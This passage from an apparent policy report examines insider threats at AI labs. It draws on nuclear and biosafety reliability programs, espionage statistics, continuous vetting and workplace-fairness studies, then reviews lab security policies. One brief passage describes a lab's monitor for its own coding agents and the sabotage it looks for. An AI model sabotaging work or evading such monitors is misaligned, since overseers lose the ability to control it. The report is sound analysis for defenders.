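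Between renewals, the program depends heavily on people reporting problems. According to FindLaw's *Medical assessment*, staff must immediately report any physical or mental condition that needs medication or treatment, and a doctor or psychologist then decides whether to recommend temporary removal. Supervisors can also take someone off the work at once. They must then notify a program manager in writing, and the manager keeps the person off the work until the program has evaluated them.

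Under an older text of the rules on the legal site Chan Robles, the deciding official can reinstate a temporarily removed employee, extend the removal until the employee completes a step such as treatment, or recommend revoking the certification. Some employees who return face three years of counseling and unannounced drug or alcohol tests. Temporary removal alone is not a reason to cut pay or benefits, so an employee who admits to an illness risks less than the Germanwings co-pilot did.

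The weapons program gives commanders a larger role. They normally decide who is fit for nuclear duty, and they assess their staff constantly, on duty and off, according to Colón-Francia and Fortner's *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (2014). A commander who decides that someone no longer meets the standards must notify that person in writing, with reasons, within 15 days (ClearanceJobs, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained*, 2025). A second official reviews the decision and may ask doctors, personnel officials and the person concerned for an explanation. The person stays off nuclear duties in the meantime.

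An AI lab could copy the written reasons, the second reviewer and the protected pay without supervising employees' private lives. The duty to report every treatment would be riskier to copy, since some staff would probably avoid the doctor, as many pilots do.

### What removals measure

The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education's *Personnel Security Assurance Program* (2001) covers removals from a forerunner of the Human Reliability Program between 1992 and 2000. Most removals were administrative, because people retired, paperwork arrived late, or a job changed and no longer needed certification. Doubts about someone's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability generally accounted for less than 5 percent of removals each year, so the total number of removals is not a count of dangers avoided.

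The 5 percent is a share of removals, not of staff. Counting every removal as an unreliable person caught would overstate the number caught at least twentyfold.

Even the number of people removed for unreliability does not measure how many attacks a program prevented, since most of those people would probably have done nothing if they had stayed. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, an article based largely on work at PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's personnel security research center, counts over 200 convicted spies since the Second World War among more than 20 million people with clearances, or about 1 in 100,000. If the people a program removed were each 100 times as likely as the average clearance holder to become a spy, it would have to remove 1,000 of them, on average, to stop one spy.

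A high count may also just reflect strict rules, and staff who have learned to hide their problems may keep the count low. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5210.42* (2015), the manual for the weapons program, includes a format for an annual status report. A useful report for an AI lab would also record how many people returned to work and whether any of them later caused trouble.

### The anthrax letters

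Biology resembles AI research more closely than nuclear weapons work does. Most biologists do unclassified work, share materials with colleagues abroad and could move to another field if the rules became too burdensome.

In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to people in the United States, infecting 22 and killing five. In August 2008, the Justice Department said that it had intended to seek charges against Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, but that he had killed himself before it could.

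Ivins had sought psychiatric help by 2000, and that year he told a colleague by email that he was having paranoid thoughts. He kept his access to anthrax. Outside experts who examined his psychiatric records reported in 2011 that his history would have disqualified him from a security clearance, and that the Army could have found it if anyone had followed up. If they are right, reading existing records was more important than a new psychological test.

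It is less certain that Ivins sent the letters. He died before a court could test the evidence, and a National Research Council committee concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The FBI also relied on other evidence, such as his late hours in the laboratory, so the committee's finding does not clear him. But the FBI had earlier spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill. The government later cleared him and paid millions of dollars to settle his lawsuit.

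A reliability program does not have to determine whether Ivins sent the letters. If he was too ill to work safely with anthrax in 2000, removing him would have been right even if someone else sent them. A program that assesses only fitness for the job can act earlier than a criminal investigation, and without accusing anyone.

### The 2009 advice against a national program

The anthrax investigation led to calls for stricter checks on people who work with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates as severe threats. The government consulted its biosecurity advisory board, NSABB. NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) recommended against a compulsory national reliability program, though the board had received no briefing on what the anthrax case revealed about personnel checks.

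These scientists already had to pass a check of criminal, immigration and terrorism records every five years, and the FBI had begun rechecking names about every six months. Fewer than 1 percent of applicants fell into a barred category. NSABB thought this suggested that laboratories were already screening out unsuitable people, or that the check deterred them. But the rate would also be low if hardly any unsuitable people worked in the field, or if the records did not reveal them.

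The board's best argument was the lack of evidence for anything more. It listed the qualities it wanted in these scientists, such as being emotionally stable, having sound judgment and not being vulnerable to coercion, and then looked for ways to measure them. It found little evidence that the usual tests would identify an insider, and no objective way to turn their results into a decision. Psychological tests could often detect major mental illness, but detecting malicious intent seemed "if not impossible, at least extremely difficult".

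Credit checks had a similar weakness. The board considered them essentially meaningless as a measure of reliability, because a graduate student and a tenured professor may have very different debts for innocent reasons. This objection applies less to an AI lab, where staff in sensitive posts may be well paid. A sudden debt would be more unusual there, though still far more likely to reflect a divorce than a theft.

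The board also worried that the most talented young researchers might choose fields with fewer rules, and that research might move abroad. Those who stayed might become isolated from other scientists, which the board thought could even increase insider risk. These were predictions, and the board may have been inclined to believe them because its task included protecting the pace of research.

The board also required less evidence for the measures it preferred. It recommended engaged leadership, close teams and reporting by colleagues because many of the people it consulted considered them the best defense, although it had not accepted expert opinion as enough to support psychological testing. Still, these measures cost little and are unlikely to do much harm if they fail.

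Some of NSABB's reasoning depends on biology. Most select agents also occur in nature, so someone refused access to a laboratory might find them in soil or a sick animal. A frontier model's weights have no natural source, which makes guarding access to them more worthwhile. However, an inventory check would not reveal the theft of either, because a thief can grow a large quantity of a pathogen from a tiny sample and can copy weights without removing anything.

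NSABB's *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability* also recorded a general lack of support for a two-person rule. In a high-containment laboratory, this rule can require a second scientist to be present throughout an experiment. A second person at an AI lab would need far less time to approve a transfer of model weights, so biologists' reluctance is a poor guide to what AI staff would accept.

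The board left individual institutions free to set up their own programs and asked them to monitor the results. In 2012, the US government went further and required laboratories with the most dangerous agents to assess people's suitability before giving them access and to keep assessing it afterward. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) had given a reason for continued assessment, noting that the people accused or convicted in several major American terrorism and espionage cases had already passed their screening.

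### Americans who became spies

Espionage provides the largest set of cases. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) examines 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses, using public sources that PERSEREC had collected. When their offenses began, 138 had a security clearance, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown.

About two-thirds had therefore passed government vetting, but this does not show that vetting fails. A clearance gives people access to secrets, so most spies would have one even if vetting kept out nearly everyone who would go on to spy. To measure the effect of vetting, researchers would need to know how many of the people it rejected would have become spies.

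The 62 people in Herbig's list without a clearance also matter to a lab, because 21 of them had an accomplice with access to secrets and another 12 relied on information they remembered or had kept from when they had access themselves. A lab faces this second risk even after it cancels a departing employee's password.

*Seven Science-Based Commandments* concludes that all but one of more than 200 convicted spies seem to have entered government work without harmful intentions. The exception is Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency. This strongly supports watching over staff after hiring, but the count leaves out a similar case because it covers only convicted spies. Herbig describes Marta Rita Velazquez, whom Cuba recruited in 1983 and who then recruited Montes, her fellow student. Velazquez worked for several American agencies from 1989, moved to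 Sweden in 2002 and has never stood trial.

Recruited spies seem harder to stop than volunteers, which is another reason to suspect that known cases undercount planted agents. In *Espionage by the Numbers*, Fischer analyzed an earlier version of the same database, with 148 cases up to 1998. Authorities stopped almost 40 percent of the volunteers before they could pass anything on, but only 7 percent of the recruited spies.

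The table shows the sole or main motive that Herbig's team assigned to each of the 209 people, grouped by when they began. "Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause before the United States, and "ingratiation" means wanting to please someone.

| Main motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
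| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| Coercion, thrills or recognition | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

Money was the main motive for nearly half of the spies, but it has become less dominant, and since 1990 divided loyalties have been almost as common. Coercion was the main motive in only five cases, all begun before 1980, so vetting that concentrates on secrets a blackmailer could use addresses a rare route into espionage. Herbig warns that assigning motives from public records is subjective, and that spies often justify themselves after their arrest.

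Few of the spies became rich. Among those who began after 1989 and whose payments are known, 68 percent received nothing, in many cases because the authorities caught them first or because they had not asked for money. A lab's staff could still be tempted to spy for money, even though their stock options are probably worth more than most spies ever earn. People in financial trouble may not calculate carefully, and Heuer argues in *The Insider Espionage Threat* that for many spies money represents success or self-esteem.

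In *Why Spy Now?* (2017), published in the CIA's journal, the psychologist Wilder argues that three things lead a person to spy: a personality weakness, a personal crisis and an opportunity. Support after hiring could in principle ease the crisis. But Wilder notes that a great many people with the same traits never do anything wrong, and that colleagues may not see the crisis. Years of silent anger over a slight, unlike an impending bankruptcy, may leave no record.

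Having foreign relatives can be a misleading warning sign. Fischer found that at least 39 percent of the 148 offenders had them, a substantially higher share than among cleared staff overall. But in most of these cases the relative played no part in the recruitment, and most of the relatives lived in or came from friendly countries. An AI lab that treated foreign family as a danger sign would put much of its staff under suspicion and gain very little information.

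Aldrich Ames, the usual example of a spy whom a formal test missed, was a CIA officer who began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. According to *Why Spy?* (2017), he first received $50,000 for the names of two KGB officers who were secretly working for the FBI, and the KGB later gave him $2 million. One case cannot establish how often polygraphs fail, but Ames's unexplained wealth should have counted for more than his test results.

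### Continuous vetting

For decades, the US government reinvestigated people with clearances only every five to ten years. *Seven Science-Based Commandments* reports that some convicted spies saw the gap as a chance to misbehave and planned to leave before the next check. By October 2021, the Defense Department had replaced this system with continuous vetting for all its clearance holders (Bertuca, 2021, *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*).

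The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, shows that 78 percent of the federal workforce, more than 4.4 million people, was enrolled in continuous vetting by the end of June 2026. The government stopped offering the old periodic reinvestigations that month, with a few exceptions, and plans to enroll everyone by September 2028.

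In principle, continuous vetting should reveal some problems years earlier than periodic checks. If problems arise at random times, a check every five years finds them two and a half years later on average, and a check every ten years finds them five years later. An automatic search could find an arrest within days. This is only a calculation, and it applies only to problems that appear in a database. The council's figures do not include how much sooner problems are now found.

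They do separate alerts that gave security staff new information from alerts about problems the employee or someone else had already reported. This is a sensible way to judge the system, since an alert about a known problem adds nothing. The council says that continuous vetting still produces useful new information, but a new problem can have nothing to do with espionage. At the rate of 1 in 100,000, about 44 of 4.4 million people would ever be convicted of spying.

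Continuous vetting also requires people to investigate its alerts. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that the number of alert cases awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. The council rated the government's progress on managing risk as "Poor", mainly because improvements to continuous vetting were late. Jamison's *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (2026) reports that contractors were asking for more data on the system in September 2026, and that one company said unresolved alerts had delayed employees' moves into new positions.

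An AI lab would have far fewer staff to check and could probably avoid such a backlog, but its checks would still find mainly arrests and debts. Neither would have revealed that Linwei Ding was copying Google's files or that he had founded a company in China.

### Colleagues who notice and say nothing

Coworkers may notice things about an insider that no database contains. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Bunn and Sagan collected cases in which organizations had such information and failed to use it. They write mainly for nuclear facilities, where insiders were involved in every theft of material whose circumstances are known. They warn managers not to assume that serious insider problems happen only elsewhere, that background checks will solve them, or that someone will recognize and act on warning signs.

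One example is Nidal Hasan, the Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. He had openly made extreme statements to fellow officers, yet his official evaluations remained positive and the Army promoted him. The officers already knew about the statements and had to write them down, however awkward that was, and pass them to someone who would act.

*Seven Science-Based Commandments* also finds that in most of the insider incidents investigators have assessed, someone had noticed worrying behavior and either did not report it or saw others mishandle the report. People stay silent out of loyalty, fear of retaliation, or reluctance to get a colleague fired. Others assume somebody else will report the behavior. Many do not know what to report or what will happen afterward.

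As with accident investigations, nobody counts the harmless colleagues who behaved the same way. The article gives two examples of signs that can mislead. An employee with slurred speech may be drunk or may have diabetes and low blood sugar. One who opens files outside their job may be stealing them or may want to understand the organization better.

A lab that persuades staff to report more will therefore receive mostly reports about harmless people, and its treatment of those people will affect whether anyone reports again. NSABB expected most worrying behavior to be the temporary result of a divorce, an illness or a death in the family. It recommended procedures to protect people who report in good faith and the people they report, and to discourage malicious complaints. It also recommended telling junior staff whom to approach about a senior colleague. At an AI lab, the contact for concerns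 about an executive should not work for that executive.

Clear rules about particular acts would probably help more than a general request to report suspicious colleagues. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge at Google while he was abroad may have thought of it as a small favor. If a rule banned using another person's badge and required anyone asked to do so to report the request, staff would not have to judge whether a friend is a spy.

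## Experiments on fair treatment, support and misconduct

Case records cannot show whether an employee who stole would have stayed honest under a better manager. Studies that compare staff who were treated differently provide better evidence, but they measure missing tools, small sums of cash, sick leave and health, not espionage.

### Theft during a pay cut

The best-known study, Greenberg's *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990), tested whether a proper explanation of a pay cut would affect how much workers stole. A manufacturer of small mechanical parts in the American Midwest had lost two large contracts. Instead of laying anyone off, it cut pay by 15 percent for ten weeks at two of its plants.

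Greenberg chose at random which plant would get the full explanation. At that plant, the company president held a 90-minute meeting, showed charts of the company's cash flow, said the pay cut would apply to everyone and prevent layoffs, and repeatedly expressed regret. Questions took up about an hour of the meeting. At the other plant, a vice president announced the cut in 15 minutes and took one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane. A third plant did not depend on the lost contracts, so it kept its normal pay and served as a comparison.

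Each week, headquarters staff calculated the percentage of inventory that had disappeared without a known reason such as sale, waste or ordinary use. They did not know what the study was testing. Losses differed between the three plants during the cut, but were similar in the ten weeks before it and the ten weeks after it ended.

| Pay at the plant | Explanation | Inventory missing during the cut | Resignations during the cut |
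|---|---|---|---|
| Cut by 15% | Brief | 8.9% | 12 |
| Cut by 15% | Full | 5.7% | 1 |
| Unchanged | None | 3.7% | 0 |

Compared with the plant on normal pay, losses were 5.2 percentage points higher after the brief explanation and 2.0 points higher after the full one. The increase was about 60 percent smaller with the full explanation. Theft still rose among workers who heard it, even though they said their pay was about as fair as before. Some of them may have stolen because they were short of money.

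The timing is good evidence that the pay cut caused the extra theft, since losses rose when pay fell and dropped when it recovered. The evidence that the explanation affected theft is weaker because only one plant received each version. Workers at one plant may have been more tolerant of pilfering and would have stolen more during any pay cut. Random assignment had a 50% chance of giving that plant the brief explanation, and the result would then have looked the same even if the explanation had no effect. Measuring losses for ten weeks does not solve this problem because all ten figures come from the same plant.

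The two meetings also differed in length, detail, sympathy and the rank of the speaker, so the study cannot show which of these mattered. It also cannot show who took the missing goods. Greenberg points out that the angriest workers may have stolen before they resigned. If so, a lab would need to monitor what departing employees copy, as well as explain its decisions properly.

### Later studies of fairness and theft

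In *Stealing in the Name of Justice*, Greenberg (1993) studied the question in a laboratory and examined the effects of information and interpersonal treatment separately. Students did a task for pay, and those who got a curt, uninformative explanation of the pay rate were more likely to take extra money than those who got a full one, according to 1cademy's *Greenberg's (1993) Study on Procedural Justice and Employee Theft*. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was due to something peculiar to one factory. But a student who takes a little of a researcher's money risks far less than an employee who steals a model.

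Whether people steal also depends on who they think the victim is. Ohio State University's *Nearly any employee may be willing to steal from their companies* describes a later experiment by Greenberg in which people could take more money than they were due. Almost nobody did so when they thought the money belonged to the individual managers running the survey. Some did when they thought it belonged to the company, and their behavior then depended strongly on their level of moral development and on whether their office had an ethics program. Someone who copies model weights also takes them from a company, so reluctance to steal from another person may offer little protection.

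Surveys outside the laboratory support only part of this account. *Correlates of Employee Theft* surveyed staff at 18 fast-food restaurants that had a problem with theft. The amount of theft staff reported seeing was related to how fair they thought the restaurant's procedures were and how wrong they thought stealing was. It was not related to the fairness of their pay, how considerately managers treated them or whether they liked their jobs. If pay mattered as little as this suggests, fair procedures would matter more than generous salaries. But the survey did not change anyone's treatment, and theft by colleagues may itself make a workplace seem badly run.

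Brightmine's *Higher Wages Could Mean Lower Employee Theft, Study Says* describes research by Chen and Sandino, who found less employee theft in shops that paid higher wages. They suggest that better-paid staff are happier and have more to lose, but also that better-paying shops attract more honest applicants. If higher pay works by attracting honest applicants, raising the pay of existing staff would change little. Even if a raise did reduce theft, the savings might not cover its cost.

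CBIA's *Employees Might Cheat More for Less* reports research by John, Loewenstein and Rick, who found that comparisons with better-paid people motivate poorly paid people to cheat. An AI researcher on a very high salary may still resent a colleague who earns three times as much. However, the people in the finding were poorly paid as well as paid less than others, so it does not establish that wealthy people respond in the same way.

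### Carnegie Mellon's research on support

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have applied these ideas to insider risk. They focus on perceived organizational support, the extent to which employees believe their employer values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Moore, Perl and colleagues argue that employers rely too heavily on restrictions, monitoring and punishment, and should do more to make staff want to protect the organization.

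The researchers first rated three disgruntled insiders from public records. All three seemed to feel unsupported by their employer, but only two were disengaged from their work and only one was on bad terms with colleagues. An insider can therefore be friendly and hard-working. That all three seemed to feel unsupported is unsurprising, because the researchers picked cases that involved disgruntlement.

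The team then surveyed members of a group for professionals who work on insider threats. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat* (2017) reports usable responses from 23 of about 90 organizations. One person at each organization estimated how supported its staff felt, how fairly it treated them, and how often they committed computer-related theft, sabotage and similar misconduct. On five-point scales, each extra point of support was associated with about one point less misconduct (95 percent confidence interval, 0.4 to 2.7 points). The association between fairness and misconduct was about a third as strong.

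These numbers measure the impressions of 23 people. The same person rated both support and misconduct, so someone who thought well of the employer could easily have rated it favorably on both. Only five respondents answered every question, and the team filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Even if the link is real, misconduct could be the cause, because an organization that has suffered several thefts may introduce strict controls that make staff feel less supported. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot generalize from their sample to other organizations.

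They also built a computer model of an organization with about 1,000 staff. In the model, improving satisfaction halved insider incidents, from about six to three in 20 years. But the model assumed that disgruntled employees cause the incidents, with 0.2 percent of them attacking each year, so the result depends on that assumption and can't be used to test it.

Grievance may be behind only 4.6 percent of malicious insider cases, based on a count of about 1,100 insiders in the university's own case collection. If so, removing every grievance would prevent fewer than one case in 20. The true share is probably higher, but it would have to be much higher for support to be a lab's main defense.

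### Whether monitoring can backfire

Some researchers fear that heavy monitoring makes employees less loyal. *Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence*, a later article by Carnegie Mellon researchers, attributes this effect to "psychological reactance", the tendency to resist limits on one's freedom. Employees who feel that their employer distrusts them may stop caring about its rules and follow only those it can enforce.

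The article does not test this with an experiment. It cites a survey in which insider-risk professionals worried that too much control could infringe employees' rights, slow their work, damage trust and drive good people away. These harms are plausible, but none of them is an increase in rule-breaking. The article also cites evidence that giving employees more control over their work can reduce the dissatisfaction that comes with monitoring, but dissatisfied employees do not necessarily steal.

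Monitoring could increase or reduce misconduct, depending on how many people it deters and how many it provokes. Suppose it makes 20 percent more employees want to break a rule but stops 30 percent of those who want to. Rule-breaking would fall by 16 percent (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84). If it stopped only 10 percent, rule-breaking would rise by 8 percent (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). Logging every transfer of model weights probably deters more misconduct relative to what it provokes than reading private messages does, since it intrudes less and covers the act a lab most wants to prevent.

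A lab could test the effect of new monitoring by introducing it to randomly chosen teams first. It would need to measure misconduct in a way that did not depend on the monitoring software. Otherwise the monitored teams would appear to break more rules only because the lab was seeing more of what they did.

*Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence* accepts that controls are essential but recommends pairing them with protections for staff. For example, an employer that punishes rule violations should also have a confidential grievance procedure, and investigators should look for evidence that clears a suspect as well as evidence of guilt. Looking for evidence that clears a suspect is worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce misconduct, because most people a lab investigates will probably be harmless.

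### Wellness programs and the people who join them

A lab might hope to support its staff with a wellness program, which is easier to buy than better management. The strongest evidence on such programs comes from an experiment at the University of Illinois, reported in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2020). Of the 12,459 employees invited, 4,834 joined. The researchers randomly assigned 3,300 of them to a group that could use a new program and the other 1,534 to a control group that could not.

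The program lasted two years. It offered health screening, a questionnaire about habits, and activities such as exercise, weight management, financial advice and help quitting smoking. Employees got paid time off to take part and cash rewards for completing each step. But the program had no significant effect on 40 of the 42 outcomes that the researchers measured in the first year. These included medical spending, sick leave, job satisfaction and visits to the gym. Results up to 30 months after the study began were much the same.

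One of the two exceptions, the belief that managers put staff health and safety first, is relevant to insider risk because it is close to what the Carnegie Mellon researchers mean by support. J-PAL's *The Impact of a Workplace Wellness Program in Illinois*, a summary by a research center that promotes randomized trials, reports that after a year the share of people who believed this was 5.7 percentage points higher among participants. The effect had disappeared by the end of the second year, and there was no sign that it had changed how people behaved at work.

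The trial also shows how a study without random assignment could have reached the wrong answer. Before the program began, the employees who later took part already had annual medical costs $1,384 lower than those who did not. When the researchers ignored the random assignment and compared participants with nonparticipants, the program seemed to save money, as it had in earlier studies. The randomized comparison ruled that result out. In reply to a critic, Jones and colleagues added that comparing participants with nonparticipants gave wrong results even after they adjusted for many differences between the groups. A lab that compared employees who used its counseling service with those who did not could make the same mistake.

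British data on mental health programs are also discouraging. *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* (Fleming, 2024) compared participants with nonparticipants among 46,336 workers at 233 organizations. The programs included resilience training, mindfulness and well-being apps. Participants seemed no better off on several measures of well-being.

Fleming did not assign anyone to a program, so this result needs as much caution as the favorable ones. If unhappy workers are more likely to sign up, a program could raise them to their colleagues' level and still look useless. If healthier workers are more likely to sign up, as in Illinois, the programs could be worse than they look. *Estimating effects of individual-level workplace mental wellbeing interventions* (Fleming, 2023), an earlier version of the analysis, discusses this problem at length.

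That paper also explains why a program can succeed in a trial and still do little for an organization. One well-known trial of a mindfulness app found benefits, but it included only people who had answered an email advertising the app, about 13 percent of the workforce. If the others gained nothing, the average benefit across the workforce was about an eighth of the benefit to participants. An employee who is planning a theft, or who is too ill to recognize their illness, may be especially unlikely to answer such an email.

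Neither study measured theft or sabotage. They weaken the argument that wellness programs prevent such acts by making staff healthier or happier, because the programs do not seem to have that effect on staff. They provide much less evidence about treatment for seriously ill people, which is a different service from a fitness class or an app.

### The Air Force's suicide-prevention program

The US Air Force reported far better results from a program that tried to change the whole organization. The program began in 1996 with 11 initiatives. According to *Air Force Suicide Prevention Program Reduces Suicide Rate*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health, it trained all personnel in suicide prevention, taught commanders when to seek mental health care for their troops, and tried to reduce the stigma of asking for help.

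*Risk of suicide and related adverse outcomes* (2003) compared Air Force personnel who served from 1990 to 1996 with those who served from 1997 to 2002. According to the summary in *United States Air Force Suicide Prevention Program*, the risk of suicide was 33 percent lower in the later period, severe family violence 54 percent lower, homicide 51 percent lower and accidental death 18 percent lower. If the program caused these changes, supporting people in distress can also prevent them from harming others, as European regulators hoped after the Germanwings crash.

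But a before-and-after study has no comparison group that went without the program. The Air Force acted because its suicide rate was rising, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF suicide prevention recognized*. An unusually bad period tends to be followed by a better one even if nobody intervenes, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If an organization averages 12 suicides a year and starts a program after a year with 18, a return to the average would be a one-third drop even if the program had no effect.

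It probably does not explain the whole decline, because the study averaged several years before and after the program began. *Prevention Program Linked to Fewer Air Force Suicides* (Dotinga, 2010) also reports that a fall of about 21 percent lasted from 1998 to 2008, except in one year. A lasting change in the Air Force or the country is a more serious alternative explanation. NIMH notes that the Air Force shrank during the 1990s, and the people who stayed may have differed from those who left. Suicide and violence may also have been declining among civilians.

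A program that gets people into treatment could reduce both suicide and family violence, but so could a change in who served, so the wide range of improvements doesn't show which was responsible. The Air Force could have distinguished between them by starting the program at some bases a year or two before others. A lab with offices in several cities could stagger its own support program in the same way, but it would have far too few suicides or thefts to compare, so it would have to measure how many people sought help instead.

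### Which insiders this evidence reaches

The evidence on fairness applies most directly to aggrieved employees. An AI lab can upset its staff by canceling a project, reorganizing a team or taking away computing time, which was the alleged grievance in the ByteDance case. Explaining such decisions honestly and answering questions would take little time or money. But Greenberg's factory workers had an average of 11 years of schooling and worked for a company that was cutting their wages, so it is a guess that highly educated researchers with valuable stock would respond the same way.

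The size of the theft is a bigger difference between the factories and an AI lab. Losses at the factories could have risen because many workers each took a few tools, and a good explanation may have discouraged only such petty theft. Someone who would take a tool in anger may never consider stealing a model, and someone planning to found a company on stolen research, as Linwei Ding did, may have no complaint about how the employer treats people.

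Fair treatment could make it harder for a foreign state to recruit employees by giving a recruiter less resentment to exploit, but none of these experiments tested that. In the study that asked volunteers to imagine committing various offenses, feeling betrayed by their employer made them more willing to commit sabotage but not espionage. Support might also help an employee who is in debt or under threat to report a recruiter's approach, provided the employee trusts the lab to help.

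Acts of conviction are an even harder case. Carnegie Mellon University's *Positive Deterrence and its Role in Countering Extremist Acts against Organizations* (2021) extends the argument about support to people with extreme beliefs but does not test it. A fair hearing and a real change might satisfy an employee who thinks managers are ignoring a particular danger, but an employee who believes that nobody should build powerful AI would have no reason to change course just because the lab explained its decisions politely.

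The Air Force study is the most encouraging evidence on helping people in a mental crisis, though its design leaves the cause of the decline uncertain. This research does not apply to planted agents, since kind treatment would do little to stop them from stealing.

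## Measures open to AI labs and what the law allows

Frontier labs publish very little about how they choose and support the people who handle model weights, though they publish a good deal about how they protect the weights themselves. Anthropic gives the most detail and also defines which insiders its security claims do not cover.

### What labs state about insiders

Anthropic's May 2025 safety policy divided insiders into two kinds. "Basic" insiders have no access to systems that process model weights, while "sophisticated" insiders have standing access or can request temporary access. The distinction depends on access, not skill, so an ordinary engineer who can request access counts as sophisticated. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders, but ASL-3, the security standard for its more dangerous models, did not cover sophisticated insiders or anyone a state has compromised.

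The exclusion therefore covers planted agents, employees whom a state has recruited, and everyone else whose job gives them a route to the weights. Until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In its policy history, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision. It altered one footnote, but the company's claim no longer covers the people best placed to take a model.

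In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic kept the exclusion and said that stopping such insiders would take more investment in security than it had yet made. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary on the company's next report, the exclusion remained in August, and Anthropic said that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard. Stating the exclusion openly is more useful to outsiders than a vague promise to stop all insiders.

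Anthropic does not claim that its controls would stop a determined employee, but they would still hinder one. In its report on adopting ASL-3, Anthropic says that an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and that the permission then expires. Limits on how fast data can leave the network make it harder to copy a large model unnoticed. A determined employee might still persuade a busy colleague to approve a plausible request.

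Anthropic has said less about personnel measures. In October 2024 it published nonbinding plans for several levels of staff clearance, training on insider risk, and a program to encourage people to report concerns. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) emphasizes monitoring. The company aims to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats, including worrying behavior by staff.

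Such a system could raise many alerts. In February, Anthropic's monitor for its own coding agents produced about 10,000 a week before a second model filtered out common false alarms. The company had found no agent action that would contribute significantly to serious sabotage. A monitor for people would need at least as much filtering, and each remaining false alarm would put a colleague under suspicion.

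The same policy recommends more ambitious controls for the whole industry once AI can automate or greatly speed up research. These controls should apply to everyone, including the chief executive, and prevent even malicious insiders with the most access from gaining a significant ability to cause a catastrophe. This would address Banerjee and Aarne's worry about executives, but Anthropic says it cannot commit on its own to the industry-wide recommendations.

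METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. Microsoft says it will protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, partly by limiting who can access the weights. Meta would restrict access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts. xAI claims its security is enough to stop a motivated thief who is not working for a state, but does not say whether this covers thieves among its own staff. The passages METR quotes on weight security do not mention background checks, psychological assessment or support for staff.

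Labs may do more than they publish. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites a count of 33 insider-threat job advertisements at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and 22 at OpenAI, up from 9. Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) reports that labs are also recruiting from American intelligence agencies. This hiring suggests that the companies take insider threats seriously, but it does not show what they do to prevent them.

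Vetting only a lab's own employees leaves a large gap because it misses contractors. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, roughly 50,000 people who gave feedback on Anthropic's models had been vetted only by their own employers. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a software flaw to obtain a key to several models, including one that Anthropic had not released generally. They had access to that model for about two weeks but did not get the weights.

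### Security levels and graded vetting

RAND's study of model weight security defines five levels by the attackers each would probably stop. Level 3 should stop cybercrime groups or insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the most capable state hackers, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on labs' internal models, rates frontier companies at roughly level 3. That rating is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's exclusion of every insider with a route to the weights. Either the rating is too high or level 3 protects less against insiders than its definition suggests. Google DeepMind, which uses RAND's scale, recommends only level 2 for most of the dangerous capabilities it tracks. It recommends level 4 for models that can fully automate AI research, but says the whole field would have to adopt it.

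Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five levels to research know-how. Levels 1 and 2 are basic good practice. Level 3 adds a formal insider-threat program. Levels 4 and 5 add government-standard vetting, isolated facilities, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company might need government help with some of these measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't recommend a particular level, but they advise labs that may need the higher ones to start planning their personnel programs now.

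The Security Level 5 Task Force has proposed a standard for the highest security level. According to Just Security, it also grades vetting, monitoring and access controls.

Just Security's own proposal borrows from companies that handle export-controlled technology, which keep written plans for who may see what. Staff who work with unreleased models would undergo a deeper review of their "substantive contacts" with certain countries: regular travel there, continuing contact with those countries' agents or citizens, and business or financial ties. Staff in the most sensitive posts would also undergo continuous vetting and answer questions adapted from the US government's security clearance guidelines, on matters such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability.

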